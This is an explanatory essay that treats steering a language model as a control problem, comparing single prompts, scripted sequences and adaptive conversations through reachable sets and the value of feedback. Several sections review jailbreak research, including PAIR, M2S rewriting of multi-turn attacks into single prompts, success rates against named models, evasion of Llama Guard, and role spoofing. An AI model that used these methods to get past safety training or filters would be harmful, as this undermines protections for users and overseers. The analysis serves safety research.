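# Steering a language model through adaptive conversation compared with a single prompt

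## Single prompts, scripted sequences and adaptive conversations

A large language model is a program that continues text, and people steer it by choosing the text it continues. Often they do this in stages, typing a request, reading the reply and typing again to correct it. At other times they write one careful prompt and accept the reply. Control engineers call the first arrangement closed loop, meaning that the result of each action is used to choose the next, as when a thermostat controls the heating. The second is open loop, in which the controller follows a sequence set beforehand, like the timer on a toaster.

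The question is whether a user who adapts each message to the model's replies can reach outputs that no single prompt could have produced, or only reaches outputs that a single prompt could also produce, but sooner and more reliably. The answer matters for ordinary work, because people revise drafts over many messages, and for safety, because testers and attackers use long conversations to draw out text that a model refuses to write when asked directly.

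### From context to reply

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software around it picks one, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. If the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding, or "temperature zero"), the input determines the reply. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, as many chat products do, the same input can give different replies.

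A language model does not change between replies. It appears to remember a chat because it receives the full text again each time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning that the developer sends the full conversation history with each request. A beta feature can store the history instead. Developers can also write the earlier assistant messages themselves. The model therefore processes a conversation as one long document, with each part labelled by speaker.

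The context is all the text the model conditions on when it writes its next reply. It can include text the user never sees, such as a system prompt containing the operator's standing instructions. With some Claude models, the history also contains blocks of reasoning, whose text Anthropic leaves blank unless the developer asks for a summary. A person steering a chat therefore sees only part of what determines the next reply.

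### The dialogue as a control system

Control theory studies how to make a system do what someone wants by acting on it from outside. The survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's central idea to Norbert Wiener, who in 1948 identified feedback as the basic mechanism of self-regulating systems. Control theory describes a system with a few terms. The state is the information about the system that, together with future inputs, determines its future behaviour. The input is what the controller supplies. A readout is a measurement of the system, and its value is the output. The reachable set contains the outputs that some allowed input can produce from a given starting point.

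Here the system is the target model, whose output someone is trying to steer, and the controller is the person or program that chooses the messages. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) defines this system token by token. The state is the whole token sequence so far. At each step either the user or the model adds one token, so the state grows, whereas the state of an ordinary engineered system keeps a fixed size. The readout returns the last few tokens, so an output is an exact string. The paper excludes the trivial case in which the user types that string.

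Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, use a slower clock with one tick per turn of the conversation. Their "dialogue process" consists of three lines:

x₀ = the initial prompt

xₜ = φ(xₜ₋₁, …, x₀; uₜ₋₁, …, u₀)

yₜ = h(xₜ)

The uₜ are the controller's messages, which come from a set U of allowed inputs. The function φ is the target model, and xₜ is its reply at turn t. The readout h turns the reply into a measurement yₜ: its length, say, or its formality on a scale from 0 to 1, or a score for harmfulness. Cheng and colleagues call xₜ the state, but φ takes the entire history as its argument, and the latest reply alone does not settle what comes next. The context does, and so the word "state" fits it better:

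cₜ = (x₀, u₀, x₁, u₁, …, uₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The reachable set at turn t is then

R(x₀, U, t) = { ỹ ∈ Y : there are u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ in U for which yₜ = ỹ }

where Y is the set of possible measurements. Its members are scores and not texts. A great many different stories have a formality of 0.25, and any one of them will do. The process is controllable on a set of scores Y′ if there is some turn t at which R(x₀, U, t) = Y′ for every starting prompt x₀.

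Because text comes in discrete tokens, a model can hit only countably many scores, and a request for exactly one third might fail for that reason alone. Cheng and colleagues therefore accept any score within a margin γ of the target, and they set γ to 0.1 for formality. They also warn that their guarantees do not carry over to a new choice of inputs, readout or starting prompts. A claim that an output is "unreachable" therefore applies only to the choices under which it was tested. The reachable set may be small if U contains only requests that name a percentage, and expanding U to every message a person could type can only add to that set.

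### Four ways to choose the next message

In one task, Cheng and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for a story that a separate scoring model would rate as 25.65% formal. The task is harmless, its result is a clear number, and it shows how four kinds of controller differ.

The simplest controller sends a single prompt. It picks one message a, sends it in a fresh chat, and stands or falls by the one reply:

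u₀ = a, judged on y₁

In the recorded run, the opening request included five sample sentences of known formality. The resulting story scored 12.27%, missing the target by more than the ten-point margin. With only a single prompt, there would be no chance to correct the miss.

A scripted sequence has several messages, all of them settled before the chat begins:

uₜ = aₜ, with a₀, a₁, a₂, … fixed in advance

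Suppose the second line of the script asks for something slightly more formal. That request suits a first story at 12.27%, but the script would also send it after a story at 40%, when it would push the wrong way. The target model has its first story in the context and may build on it, but the controller ignores that story. This is open-loop control. *Basics of Reachability Analysis* defines an open-loop control as a function of time only, u = u(t), and a closed-loop control as a function of time and state, u = u(t, x(t)).

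In an adaptive conversation the controller follows a rule π that takes the chat so far and returns the next message:

uₜ = π(cₜ)

In the recorded run, the controller, a short program, read the score of 12.27% and sent a message saying that the answer was too informal and requesting another try. The second story scored 25.24%. A rule for choosing the next message need not use everything in the context. This one used only the requested number and the measured one to fill in a template, while a human user would have read the story as well. The rule may also involve chance. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which studies attacks on safety training, describes both sides of the loop with probabilities. The attacker draws each message from a distribution that depends on the goal and the dialogue so far, and the target draws each reply from a distribution that depends on the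 dialogue and the new message.

The remaining controller also reads replies, but it never continues a chat. In a search across separate chats, it uses the replies to earlier prompts p₁, …, pᵢ to write a better one, and sends that in a fresh chat:

pᵢ₊₁ = σ(p₁, r₁, …, pᵢ, rᵢ), where rᵢ = φ(x₀; pᵢ)

Here σ is the controller's rule and rᵢ is the reply to prompt i. A user who asked for 25.65% and got 12.27% might guess that the model undershoots, open a new window and ask for 38%. The new context contains nothing from the first attempt, so the feedback passes only through the user's notes. The search ends with a single prompt, whose output belongs to R(x₀, U, 1).

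The best-known example is PAIR, which Chao, Robey and colleagues built to test safety training and described in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). PAIR uses a second language model to find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the target model to produce content it should refuse. This attacker keeps the full record of its attempts, the replies and a judge's verdicts. Chao and colleagues write that the target "responds without context or history". A controller's budget is the number of turns, retries and calls to the target model it may use. PAIR's budget was 30 parallel streams of at most three attempts each, or at most 90 calls per request.

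Chao and colleagues measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests for which a judge rules that the target complied. Over 100 requests, the rate was 88% for Vicuna-13B, 73% for Gemini-Pro, 48% for GPT-4, 4% for Llama-2 and 0% for Claude-2. Newer models have long since replaced all five. The paper describes the exchange between attacker and target as conversational, but only the attacker sees the earlier prompts and replies, while the target receives each prompt on its own. PAIR is therefore no evidence that conversations work better than single prompts. If anything, it is evidence of how effective a single prompt can become when the attacker reads the target's replies to earlier attempts.

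### Existence, search and reliability

When people say that a model "can be steered" to an output, they may mean that some input produces it, that a controller could find such an input within its budget, or that the input works again when resent. These claims need different evidence, but papers conflate them.

An output is in the reachable set if some prompt produces it, but nobody can settle whether such a prompt exists by listing all possible prompts. Bhargava and colleagues proved a limit for a single self-attention layer, the component of a model that passes information between tokens. If the fixed part of the text moves the layer's output too far from the target, no prompt of k tokens or fewer can correct it. The threshold rises in proportion to k, so the theorem rules out less as prompts get longer, and it doesn't cover a whole model. They also searched for short prompts that would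 make a chosen token the model's most likely next token. With passages from Wikipedia, prompts of up to ten tokens did this for the true next token more than 97% of the time. For targets sampled from the whole of Falcon-7b's ranking, including unlikely tokens, the success rate was 46.43%.

A successful search proves that an output is reachable, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is unreachable. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their results a lower bound, yet they also describe the other half of those sampled tokens as "unreachable" rather than "not found", which would have been accurate.

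Cheng and colleagues estimate reachable sets by sampling. They draw m input sequences from some distribution, run the dialogues, and record which of N bins of the measurement scale the outcomes land in. If a bin has probability at least p of catching any one run, all m runs miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ, and the chance of missing at least one of N such bins is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep that below δ they require

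m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) )

With formality in ten bins, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, 528 dialogues are enough. The bound has the great advantage of requiring no knowledge of how the model works, but it covers only outcomes that the sampled inputs produce with probability at least p. If a score can be reached only by a prompt that one user in a million would think of, its probability is below p and the bound does not cover it. The method therefore estimates the set of outputs that this sort of user, sending this sort of message, will come across, rather than every output that some prompt could produce.

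The definition of R(x₀, U, t) requires only a list of messages, with no feedback from the replies. If the target model is deterministic, sending the messages from any adaptive conversation as a script produces the same replies. Scripted sequences and adaptive conversations can therefore reach exactly the same outputs from such a model in the same number of turns, and reading the replies can help only in finding the messages to send.

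When a model samples its replies at random, showing that a prompt can produce a given output means little, since at a high enough temperature the model can emit any string with some tiny probability. The prompt's reliability matters too. If a prompt works one time in twenty and the tries are independent, a controller that may try it in 90 fresh chats has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. That is enough for someone who needs the output once, but a product built on the prompt would fail 95% of the time. Chao and colleagues ran their targets at temperature zero and stopped each search at its first success, so their percentages measure how often an attacker can find a working prompt within 90 calls. They don't show how reliably that prompt would work on a model that samples its replies.

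Reliability was already part of the problem when Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, first posed it for chatbots whose users interleave messages with the replies. They had in mind reports from early 2023 of users who talked a public chatbot into a state where it wrote disturbing things. Their state is the context window, the last C tokens of the exchange, and the human is the controller. They define the θ-reachable set as the sentences that come out with probability at least θ. A model can reach any meaning, they argue, though perhaps with small probability. They reserve "controllable" for a stronger property, almost certain reachability: for every meaningful sentence there must be a starting input that produces it with probability close to 1 in a bounded number of steps. ("Meaningful" here means that someone could have assembled the sentence from pieces of text on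 the internet.)

For the chatbot, they use a definition of controllability without probabilities. The last ℓ tokens of the context are controllable if, for any starting context and any chosen ending, some finite series of user inputs leads from one to the other. They prove a necessary condition and a separate sufficient condition for this. They conclude that a well-trained, attentive chatbot is controllable, which a skilled adversary could exploit and a designer could counter with safeguards similar to obstacle avoidance in robotics.

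The conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The sufficient condition requires each possible choice of one particular earlier token to lead to a different next token, whatever the rest of the context, and it is hard to believe that any real model behaves this way. Soatto and colleagues reach their conclusion by postulating that a well-trained model maps meanings to meanings almost one to one, and they concede that nobody could test such a hypothesis by exhaustive search. In their equations, the user and model also alternate tokens, so the user directly writes about half of the ending that counts as "controlled". Bhargava and colleagues object to the restriction to meaningful sentences too, because it excludes the odd, ungrammatical inputs that often affect a model most. However, their own experiments cover only a single output token, and they leave chatbots to future work.

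### At turn t or by turn t

Under the definition above, a result that a user can get in one turn may not be reachable in five. R(x₀, U, t) collects the measurements at exactly turn t, so the set for turn 5 need not include the set for turn 1. Suppose a model begins every reply after its first with a stiff apology for the previous attempt. A story with a formality near zero might then be reachable at turn 1 and never again. The early outputs would remain available if the model always complied, without the apology, when asked to repeat its first story word for word, but the definition doesn't guarantee this behavior. The user also can't undo earlier turns, since each turn within a chat adds text and none removes it.

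Robotics has a second definition that avoids the oddity. LaValle (2020), in *Time-limited reachable set*, counts every state that a system reaches up to and including time t. For dialogues this becomes the union

R(x₀, U, 1) ∪ R(x₀, U, 2) ∪ … ∪ R(x₀, U, t)

which can only grow as t increases. It describes a controller that may stop as soon as it has what it wants. Most practical set-ups work like this. The formality dialogue above ended at its second reply although the experiment allowed five, and the attack loop of He and colleagues halts when the judge's score passes a threshold or the turns run out.

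The choice between the two definitions can decide a comparison before anyone collects data. If only the score at turn 5 counts, a conversation that hit its target at turn 2 and then drifted away is recorded as a failure. If the controller may stop early, it has five chances to hit the target where a single prompt has one, so it would have some advantage even if the replies it read didn't help it. A fairer baseline would be a single prompt tried in five fresh chats.

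## Can one prompt recreate what a conversation produces?

A user who adapts to a deterministic model's replies gets nothing that the same messages, sent as a script, would not have produced. One can go a step further and argue that a single message could replace the whole script:

1. The target model's next reply depends only on its context.
2. The context of any conversation is a finite string.
3. A user can supply that string as a single prompt.
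4. So whatever reply a conversation reaches, a single prompt reaches too.

Imagine that a user has exchanged several messages with a model and is one step away from the reply they want. The context at that moment is

c = (x₀, u₀, x₁, u₁, …, xₜ₋₁, uₜ₋₁)

where x₀ is the initial prompt, the u's are the user's later messages and the x's after x₀ are the model's replies. Anyone who starts again from x₀ and supplies all the rest in one go gives the model the same input. With greedy decoding the reply will be the same, and with random sampling each possible reply will have the same probability as before.

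A single prompt may even be more reliable than a conversation. Suppose the conversation works only if the model's first reply takes a certain direction, which happens half the time, and the wanted answer then follows 80% of the time. The conversation succeeds in 40% of attempts, while a prompt that already includes that first reply succeeds in 80%.

In the notation of Cheng and colleagues, the conclusion is

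R(x₀, U, t) ⊆ R(x₀, U′, 1)

where U contains the messages allowed in the conversation, and U′ contains every string (u₀, x₁, u₁, …, uₜ₋₁) that a conversation of t turns can produce with them. U′ is a much bigger set than U, and this affects how one should read experiments. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, a tutorial on applying control theory to generative models, report a test in which Gemma3-4B, a small open model, received corrections to the formality of its writing. They track how the set of scores that a user can obtain grows from turn to turn, and after five turns it covered barely half the scale. Growth of this kind might look like proof that conversation extends a model's reach. But the allowed messages were all corrections, and none of them could have carried a transcript, so the test can't show what a longer and quite different single prompt would do.

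The argument also doesn't help the user find the prompt. The string contains the model's earlier replies, so the user must either hold the conversation first or guess what the model would have said. For revision tasks, the conclusion tells us almost nothing. If the user wants the fifth draft of a letter, the string contains the fourth draft, so the "single prompt" already contains most of the answer. This is close to the trivial case that Bhargava and colleagues rule out, in which the user types the output.

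### State that the user cannot copy

A bare language model's reply depends only on its context, but products add to that context. Some have a memory feature that stores notes from earlier chats and inserts them into new ones. A new chat then starts with different context for each user, so a prompt that works for one person may fail for another.

Tools cause a different problem. If a model edits a file in the second turn, the record of the edit enters the context as text, and a user can copy that text into a new chat. The copy doesn't edit the file, though, so the model would go on to act in a world that doesn't match its own transcript. Amo Alonso and Pavone write the change of context as

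cₙ₊₁ = ψ(cₙ, aₙ, ιₙ)

where aₙ is the model's action and ιₙ is what the controller adds. In a plain chat, ψ only joins strings together. For a model that acts on the outside world, ψ includes that world, and the controller can neither inspect nor set the state it carries.

A conversation may also include hidden reasoning, which many models write before they answer and a user may never see. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, measured its effect on BFCL, a benchmark in which a model must call the right software functions, often over several turns. Keeping earlier reasoning in the history, instead of deleting it between turns, raised reasoning models' multi-turn scores by about 2–5%. The low end of that range is close to noise, since changing the random seed alone could shift multi-turn scores by up to about 3%. Still,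 someone who rebuilds a conversation from its visible messages probably leaves out text that affected the model's answers.

For memory and hidden reasoning, the first premise still holds if the context includes all the text the model receives. But then the third premise fails, because users can't send text they have never seen. The second premise holds even when a chat outgrows the model's context window, because the product has to drop or condense the older parts, and what remains is still a finite string.

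### Who may write in the model's role

A base model is a language model that has learned to continue text but has had no further training as an assistant. It processes a dialogue like any other document, with the speakers' names as ordinary words. A user can therefore write both sides of the exchange, so the four-step argument holds in full. Bhargava and colleagues let their controller override the model at any token, but they note that existing commercial interfaces may not allow this.

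Chat products generally don't let users write the assistant's turns. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) explains why. The software passes each conversation through a chat template, which marks the start and end of every message with special tokens and labels the speaker's role. Only the template can insert these tokens. If a user types the characters that represent one, the software turns them into ordinary text. The user can therefore quote or invent an assistant's reply, but can't place it in the context as a genuine assistant turn. This separation of roles is the main obstacle to the argument that one prompt can recreate what a conversation produces, because it prevents the user from reproducing the string c token for token.

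Some interfaces, including Anthropic's, let developers write the earlier assistant messages themselves. A single request can then contain an entire conversation with every role correctly marked. Leaving aside hidden reasoning and outside tools, that request can produce whatever the conversation would have produced. It is not a single prompt in the sense of one message in a fresh chat, but it requires no back-and-forth with the model.

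For the ordinary user, the obstacle matters only if the model treats its own words differently from the same words in a user's message. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* on 25 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They compared each model's internal states when the same text appeared in an assistant message, a user message and a system message. In 13 of the models, the states for the assistant message were distinct from those for the other two.

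The models' next-token predictions followed the same pattern. Li and colleagues measured how much a model's predictions differed when the same text was presented as its own and as coming from outside, then divided this by the difference between the two outside roles. The median ratio was 5.1 among models that could also recognise which messages were theirs, and 0.46 among models that showed neither ability.

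This difference affects only some kinds of answer. Li and colleagues tested six models more closely by asking them for the last number in the message, or for an unrelated multiplication. The models answered at least 93% of these questions correctly whichever role the text was in. The role mattered when the task depended on authorship, as in a guessing game where whoever wrote a certain message had chosen the secret number. So for about half of the models tested, a pasted transcript is a poor substitute for an actual conversation, mainly when the reply depends on who said what. Even then, the experiment doesn't rule out that some other wording could make up the difference.

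Models can also mistake a quoted conversation for a real one. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal states, which role the model assigns to each token. They ran gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on a harmless conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. With the correct role labels, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was still 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as user text, much as it would be if pasted into a message. Edelman and colleagues likewise found that current models judge who is speaking partly from content and layout, even though the special tokens are enough to identify the speaker.

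These findings seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who list gpt-oss-20b among the models that recognise their own messages. Both labels and style probably matter. Li and colleagues kept the wording fixed and changed only the label, so any difference had to come from the label. Ye and colleagues used passages in a very recognisable style, which outweighed the label. A transcript that sounds like the model may therefore affect it much as a real conversation would.

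Pasting a conversation's history into one message lowered performance on one benchmark and raised it on another. Liu and colleagues gave three Qwen models the same tool-calling history as chat turns and as a single message, and the models scored about 6–8% higher with the chat turns. On *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), which tests long factual answers, merging the earlier turns and the last question into one long prompt gave the best factual performance, better even than asking the question on its own. The paper attributes this to the multi-turn format making models more cautious and wordy.

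A pasted transcript sometimes works at least as well as the original conversation, though it isn't an exact copy of it. Where the transcript fails, another prompt may still work.

Length limits can also favour conversation. If a product caps the length of each message but allows many messages, a conversation can build up more context than any single message could hold. The single-layer theorem of Bhargava and colleagues suggests this could matter, because it rules out fewer outputs as prompts get longer. Filters on incoming messages can have a similar effect, since a filter that checks one message at a time covers all of a single prompt but only part of a conversation.

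### Ten tokens in, one token out

The four-step argument implies a prompt as long as the conversation it replaces. Much shorter prompts can sometimes have a large effect, and the best-known evidence comes from experiments by Bhargava and colleagues. They measured their success rate of over 97% for true next tokens on 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens, placing a prompt of at most ten tokens before each passage. The result held for all three models they tested (Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b). In another test, the targets were the 75 tokens that the model already ranked as most likely after each of 25 passages, and at least 85% of these were reachable. Prompts of at most four tokens also made a few of the model's least likely next tokens its most likely.

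These prompts had to get only one token right, so their success isn't evidence that a short prompt can make a model say anything. In a 500-token reply, a single prompt has to steer all 500 choices, each of which depends on the ones before.

Ten-token prompts can't produce nearly all of the possible 500-token replies. Falcon's vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, or 2¹⁶, so there are roughly 2¹⁶⁰ ten-token prompts, and with greedy decoding each produces one reply from a given starting point. There are about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-token strings. Most of those are gibberish, and a vast number of different texts would meet a target for a readout such as formality, so the count doesn't rule out useful long replies. But a 97% success rate on single tokens isn't evidence of similar success on whole replies.

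The experiments were also far from ordinary use of a chat product. The models date from 2023, and the prompts went directly in front of the passage, with no roles separating the two. For prompts of four tokens or more, the search used gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would alter the model's output. Computing gradients requires access to the model's parameters.

If the target model is deterministic, the initial prompt and the user's messages determine every reply, and thus the entire context. So a prompt that lists only the user's messages contains, in principle, as much information as the full conversation. Only an experiment can show whether a model can use that prompt as well as it uses the conversation.

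### Conversations rewritten as single prompts

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, tested whether a single prompt could reproduce the effect of a conversation, using attacks on safety training. They started from 537 conversations in which professional testers had gotten a model to produce harmful content. They used fixed rules to turn each conversation into a single prompt containing the tester's messages in order, without the model's replies. They call the method M2S, for "multi-turn to single-turn", and tried three formats. The prompts averaged 1,096 tokens, compared with 2,732 for the conversations with their replies.

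The judge was GPT-4o, applying a scoring method called StrongREJECT that rates the harmfulness of a reply from 0 to 1. Ha and colleagues counted 0.25 or more as a success, a threshold they chose because it agreed best with the verdicts of two safety experts. The attack success rates were:

| Target model | Messages sent turn by turn | Single prompt, worst to best format | Highest score of the three formats |
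|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |

The paper's headline result is that single prompts beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points. That figure, from the last column, compares the most harmful of three replies for each request with one run of the conversation. The best of three attempts will usually beat a single attempt, and Ha and colleagues list this best-case measure among their limitations.

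The results are more even when each method gets one try. In the twelve comparisons across the four models and three formats, the single prompt did better in six and worse in six, with an average gain of just under two points. A smaller share of its replies received the maximum score of 1, the most severe, in ten of the twelve.

That is still an impressive result for the single prompt, which performed about as well without any of the model's replies. However, the second column measures scripted conversations, not adaptive ones. The testers had written their messages while reading the replies of earlier targets, and Ha and colleagues sent those messages unchanged to four new ones. A tester responding to GPT-4o's own replies might well have done better than 71.5%.

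The single prompts also depend heavily on the conversations they were rewritten from. The testers had learned from each reply what to ask next, and the dataset contains only conversations that succeeded. M2S is therefore good evidence that effective single prompts exist, but it provides no evidence that an attacker could have written them without a conversation to draw on. Some of the testers' tactics stopped working when rewritten as a single prompt. For example, tactics that continued from a refusal seemed to need real turns, which makes sense because the single prompt leaves the refusal out.

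*MultiBreak* (2026) compared multi-turn conversations with single prompts that were not derived from them. A separate program wrote the single prompts for the same harmful requests, and they succeeded less often than the conversations. This contrast with M2S is what one would expect if much of a conversation's value lies in discovering what to say. However, the single prompts and the conversations came from different attackers, and a weaker single-prompt attacker would have produced the same gap. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) also suggest that discovery matters. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, they found that, on average, about half of a successful attack's messages were enough to recover its score in a new chat, though the attacker may have needed the other messages to find them.

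Ha and colleagues also tested whether the prompts would get past Meta's Llama Guard 3, a filter that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It classified 66.1% of the original conversations as safe, but only 56.6% to 58.5% of the single prompts, depending on the format. The single prompts had a higher pass rate, 71.0%, only when the best of three formats was chosen for each conversation. On a product with such a filter, a single prompt in a fixed format would have been somewhat less likely to reach the model. *Defensive M2S* (2026) uses the method for defense, training guard models on conversations compressed in this way.

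The paired comparison covers four models from 2024, and newer ones can behave very differently. A follow-up, *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025), sent 500 rewritten prompts to each of five models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and a stricter threshold of 0.70. The success rate was 64.8% on Qwen3-235B, 64.4% on GPT-4.1, 47.0% on Claude Sonnet 4, and zero on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

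These rates depend heavily on the sample. In a separate run with the same judge and threshold, GPT-4.1's rate was 44.8%. Kim and colleagues note that zero successes with their prompts do not prove that success is impossible. They also didn't send the original conversations to the five models, and many of those conversations came from general dialogue data rather than collections of successful attacks. So the zeros could mean that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro resist flattened conversations specifically, or that they would also have resisted the same messages sent one at a time.

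## How much reading each reply is worth

A prompt that can replace a whole conversation helps only someone who already has it. Everyone else must choose each message without being sure how the model will respond. The standard way to measure the value of the replies in control theory is to compare the best rule for choosing each message based on the replies so far with the best sequence of messages chosen without using any replies.

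Bertsekas (2015) uses a chess match to introduce the comparison in *Lecture Slides*, which follow the textbook *Dynamic Programming and Optimal Control*. A weak player meets a stronger opponent over two games. A win earns one point and a draw half a point, and if the match is level after two games, they play until somebody wins a game. The weaker player can play either timidly or boldly. Timid play usually draws, sometimes loses and never wins, while bold play never draws and wins less than half the time. In *Markov Decision Processes*, a lecture for a robotics course, Atanasov sets the chance of a draw with timid play at 90% and of a win with bold play at 45%.

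Suppose the player has to choose both styles before the match starts. Playing timidly twice wins the match 36% of the time, since it can at best lead to a tie-break. The other three plans (bold twice, bold then timid, timid then bold) all happen to win 42.5% of the time with these numbers. If the player can see the score after the first game, the best policy is to play timidly when ahead and boldly otherwise, which wins 53.7% of the time. Atanasov's slide gives 50%, but the formula beside it yields 53.7%, as does the outcome-by-outcome sum in Cut the Knot's *Right Strategy for a Weaker Player*.

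The player is now the favourite to win the match, despite being the underdog in every game. The opponent is no weaker and the player has no new moves, so the extra 11 percentage points come entirely from knowing the score.

Atanasov, in *The Dynamic Programming Algorithm*, works backwards from the second game to prove that no policy does better. A player who is ahead wins the match 94.5% of the time with timid play and about 70% with bold play. A player who is behind has a 20% chance with bold play and none with timid play. Given the better choice in each case, a bold opening wins the match 53.7% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a timid one.

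### Why an ideal controller never loses by reading

For conversations of T turns, the same comparison uses two maximum success probabilities, one over all scripts and one over all adaptive rules:

V(script) = max over a₀, …, a_T₋₁ of P(success when uₜ = aₜ)

V(adaptive) = max over π of P(success when uₜ = π(cₜ))

The value of feedback is V(adaptive) − V(script). It can't be negative, because a script is also an adaptive rule, one that sends the same message whatever the context contains. V(adaptive) is therefore a maximum over every script and many other rules.

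A conversation of two turns shows where the difference comes from. Say that the opening message u gets the reply x with probability P(x | u), and that the follow-up v then succeeds with probability q(u, x, v). Then

V(script) = max over u and v of Σₓ P(x | u) · q(u, x, v)

V(adaptive) = max over u of Σₓ P(x | u) · [ max over v of q(u, x, v) ]

The two lines differ only in where v is chosen. The script must use one follow-up that does well on average over all the replies, while the adaptive controller can use the best follow-up for each. *CMPUT 366*, Schuurmans's lecture notes on artificial intelligence, gives the same reason why the value of information is never negative. For longer conversations, one repeats this step backwards from the last turn, as in the chess match.

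The formulas also show when reading is worth nothing. If asking for a shorter draft is the best request whatever the first draft looks like, the user gains nothing by reading the replies, however much they vary. Reading also gains nothing if the target model is deterministic and the controller knows exactly how it responds, because the controller can then work out the whole exchange beforehand and write its own half as a script. Bertsekas describes this case in the slides, writing that "in deterministic problems open loop is as good as closed loop".

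The inequality may not predict experiments well, because it compares the best adaptive rule with the best script, and good adaptive rules are much harder to find than good scripts. For a toy system with 10 states, 10 possible inputs and four steps, Atanasov counts 10⁴ fixed sequences and 10³¹ adaptive policies. Working backwards finds the best policy in 310 comparisons, but it requires going through every state, and a conversation has a state for every text it might contain, so nobody can compute the optimal rule for steering a language model. Real controllers, human or automated, use a reasonable rule instead, which may well do worse than a good script.

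### The adaptivity gap

Researchers in stochastic optimisation, the study of decisions under uncertainty, usually measure the largest possible advantage of adapting with a ratio called the adaptivity gap. For a class of problems, this is the expected value of the best adaptive policy divided by that of the best non-adaptive one, in the worst case over the class. Some papers, including *Delegated Stochastic Probing* (2020), invert the ratio, which is why the same result appears as 0.63 in one place and 1.58 in another.

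That result comes from Asadpour and Nazerzadeh's *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (2009). It concerns problems with diminishing returns, such as placing sensors that may turn out to be broken, where each working sensor adds less the more area the others already cover. For such problems the gap is exactly e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, so placing all the sensors at once gives at least 63% of the expected coverage from testing each one before placing the next. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh point out that when the gap is small, one can use a simpler, fixed plan without losing much.

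In other problems, the gap has no such ceiling. Golovin and Krause, in *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010), discuss tasks where the aim is to finish a job at the lowest expected cost, so the gap compares the costs of adaptive and fixed plans. In one version of covering a set with pieces that randomly succeed or fail, the gap grows in proportion to the number of pieces available. In their own example, where the aim is to finish early on average, the gap grows at least as fast as n/log n for n items.

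A conversation may look more like the construction in *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (2026). A controller walks down a tree whose branches are active or inactive at random. The adaptive policy tests all the branches at each fork and takes an active one if it can. A non-adaptive policy must commit to one path, plus some branches beside it, before it knows which are active. As a parameter L increases, the adaptive policy's expected value grows at least in proportion to L, while that of any non-adaptive policy is at most a constant times 1/L. The ratio of the adaptive value to the non-adaptive value therefore grows at least as fast as L².

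Mathematicians designed these worst cases to be bad for fixed plans, so we can't infer from them how large the gap is for any actual language model. But they rule out a general argument that a good script always gets most of the benefit.

### A worked example

Suppose a target model's first reply is equally likely to be type A or type B. Type A might be a draft that is too long, and type B one that is too vague. The controller has two possible follow-ups. Follow-up a succeeds 90% of the time after a type A reply and 10% of the time after type B, and follow-up b has the reverse success rates.

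Any script must choose its follow-up in advance, so it succeeds with probability

½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5

An adaptive controller that reads the type and picks the matching follow-up succeeds 90% of the time. The best script also makes two calls to the target model but succeeds 50% of the time, so the value of feedback is 40 percentage points and the ratio is 1.8. The ratio can exceed the sensor theorem's bound of 1.58 because the theorem assumes that items succeed or fail independently, and here the follow-up's chances depend on the first reply. If there were n equally likely types, and each needed its own follow-up and failed with any other, the best script would succeed 1/n as often as the adaptive controller.

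The script can also try again in a fresh chat. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Two runs of the script give 75% and four runs about 94%. It is also worth adding a single prompt that works only 30% of the time, since it costs one call where the others cost two. If all three controllers may retry until their calls run out, they compare as follows:

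| Controller | 2 calls | 4 calls | 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, retried | 51% | 76% | 94.2% |
| Script, retried | 50% | 75% | 93.8% |
| Adaptive conversation, retried | 90% | 99% | 99.99% |

The weak single prompt does slightly better than the two-turn script at every budget in the table, even though it succeeds in only 30% of attempts and the script succeeds in 50%. Comparing success rates per attempt would make the script look better, but its only advantage is that each attempt uses two calls instead of one.

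The adaptive controller has a real advantage, but its size depends on how calls are counted. One adaptive conversation succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 30% for one prompt. With two calls each, the rates are 90% and 51%. With seven calls, the single prompt reaches about 92%, which is better than one adaptive conversation. Someone who keeps trying until something works needs an average of 2.2 calls with the adaptive controller, 3.3 with the single prompt and 4 with the script. Feedback therefore saves this user about one call in three compared with the single prompt, which is useful but a much smaller advantage than 90% against 30% suggests.

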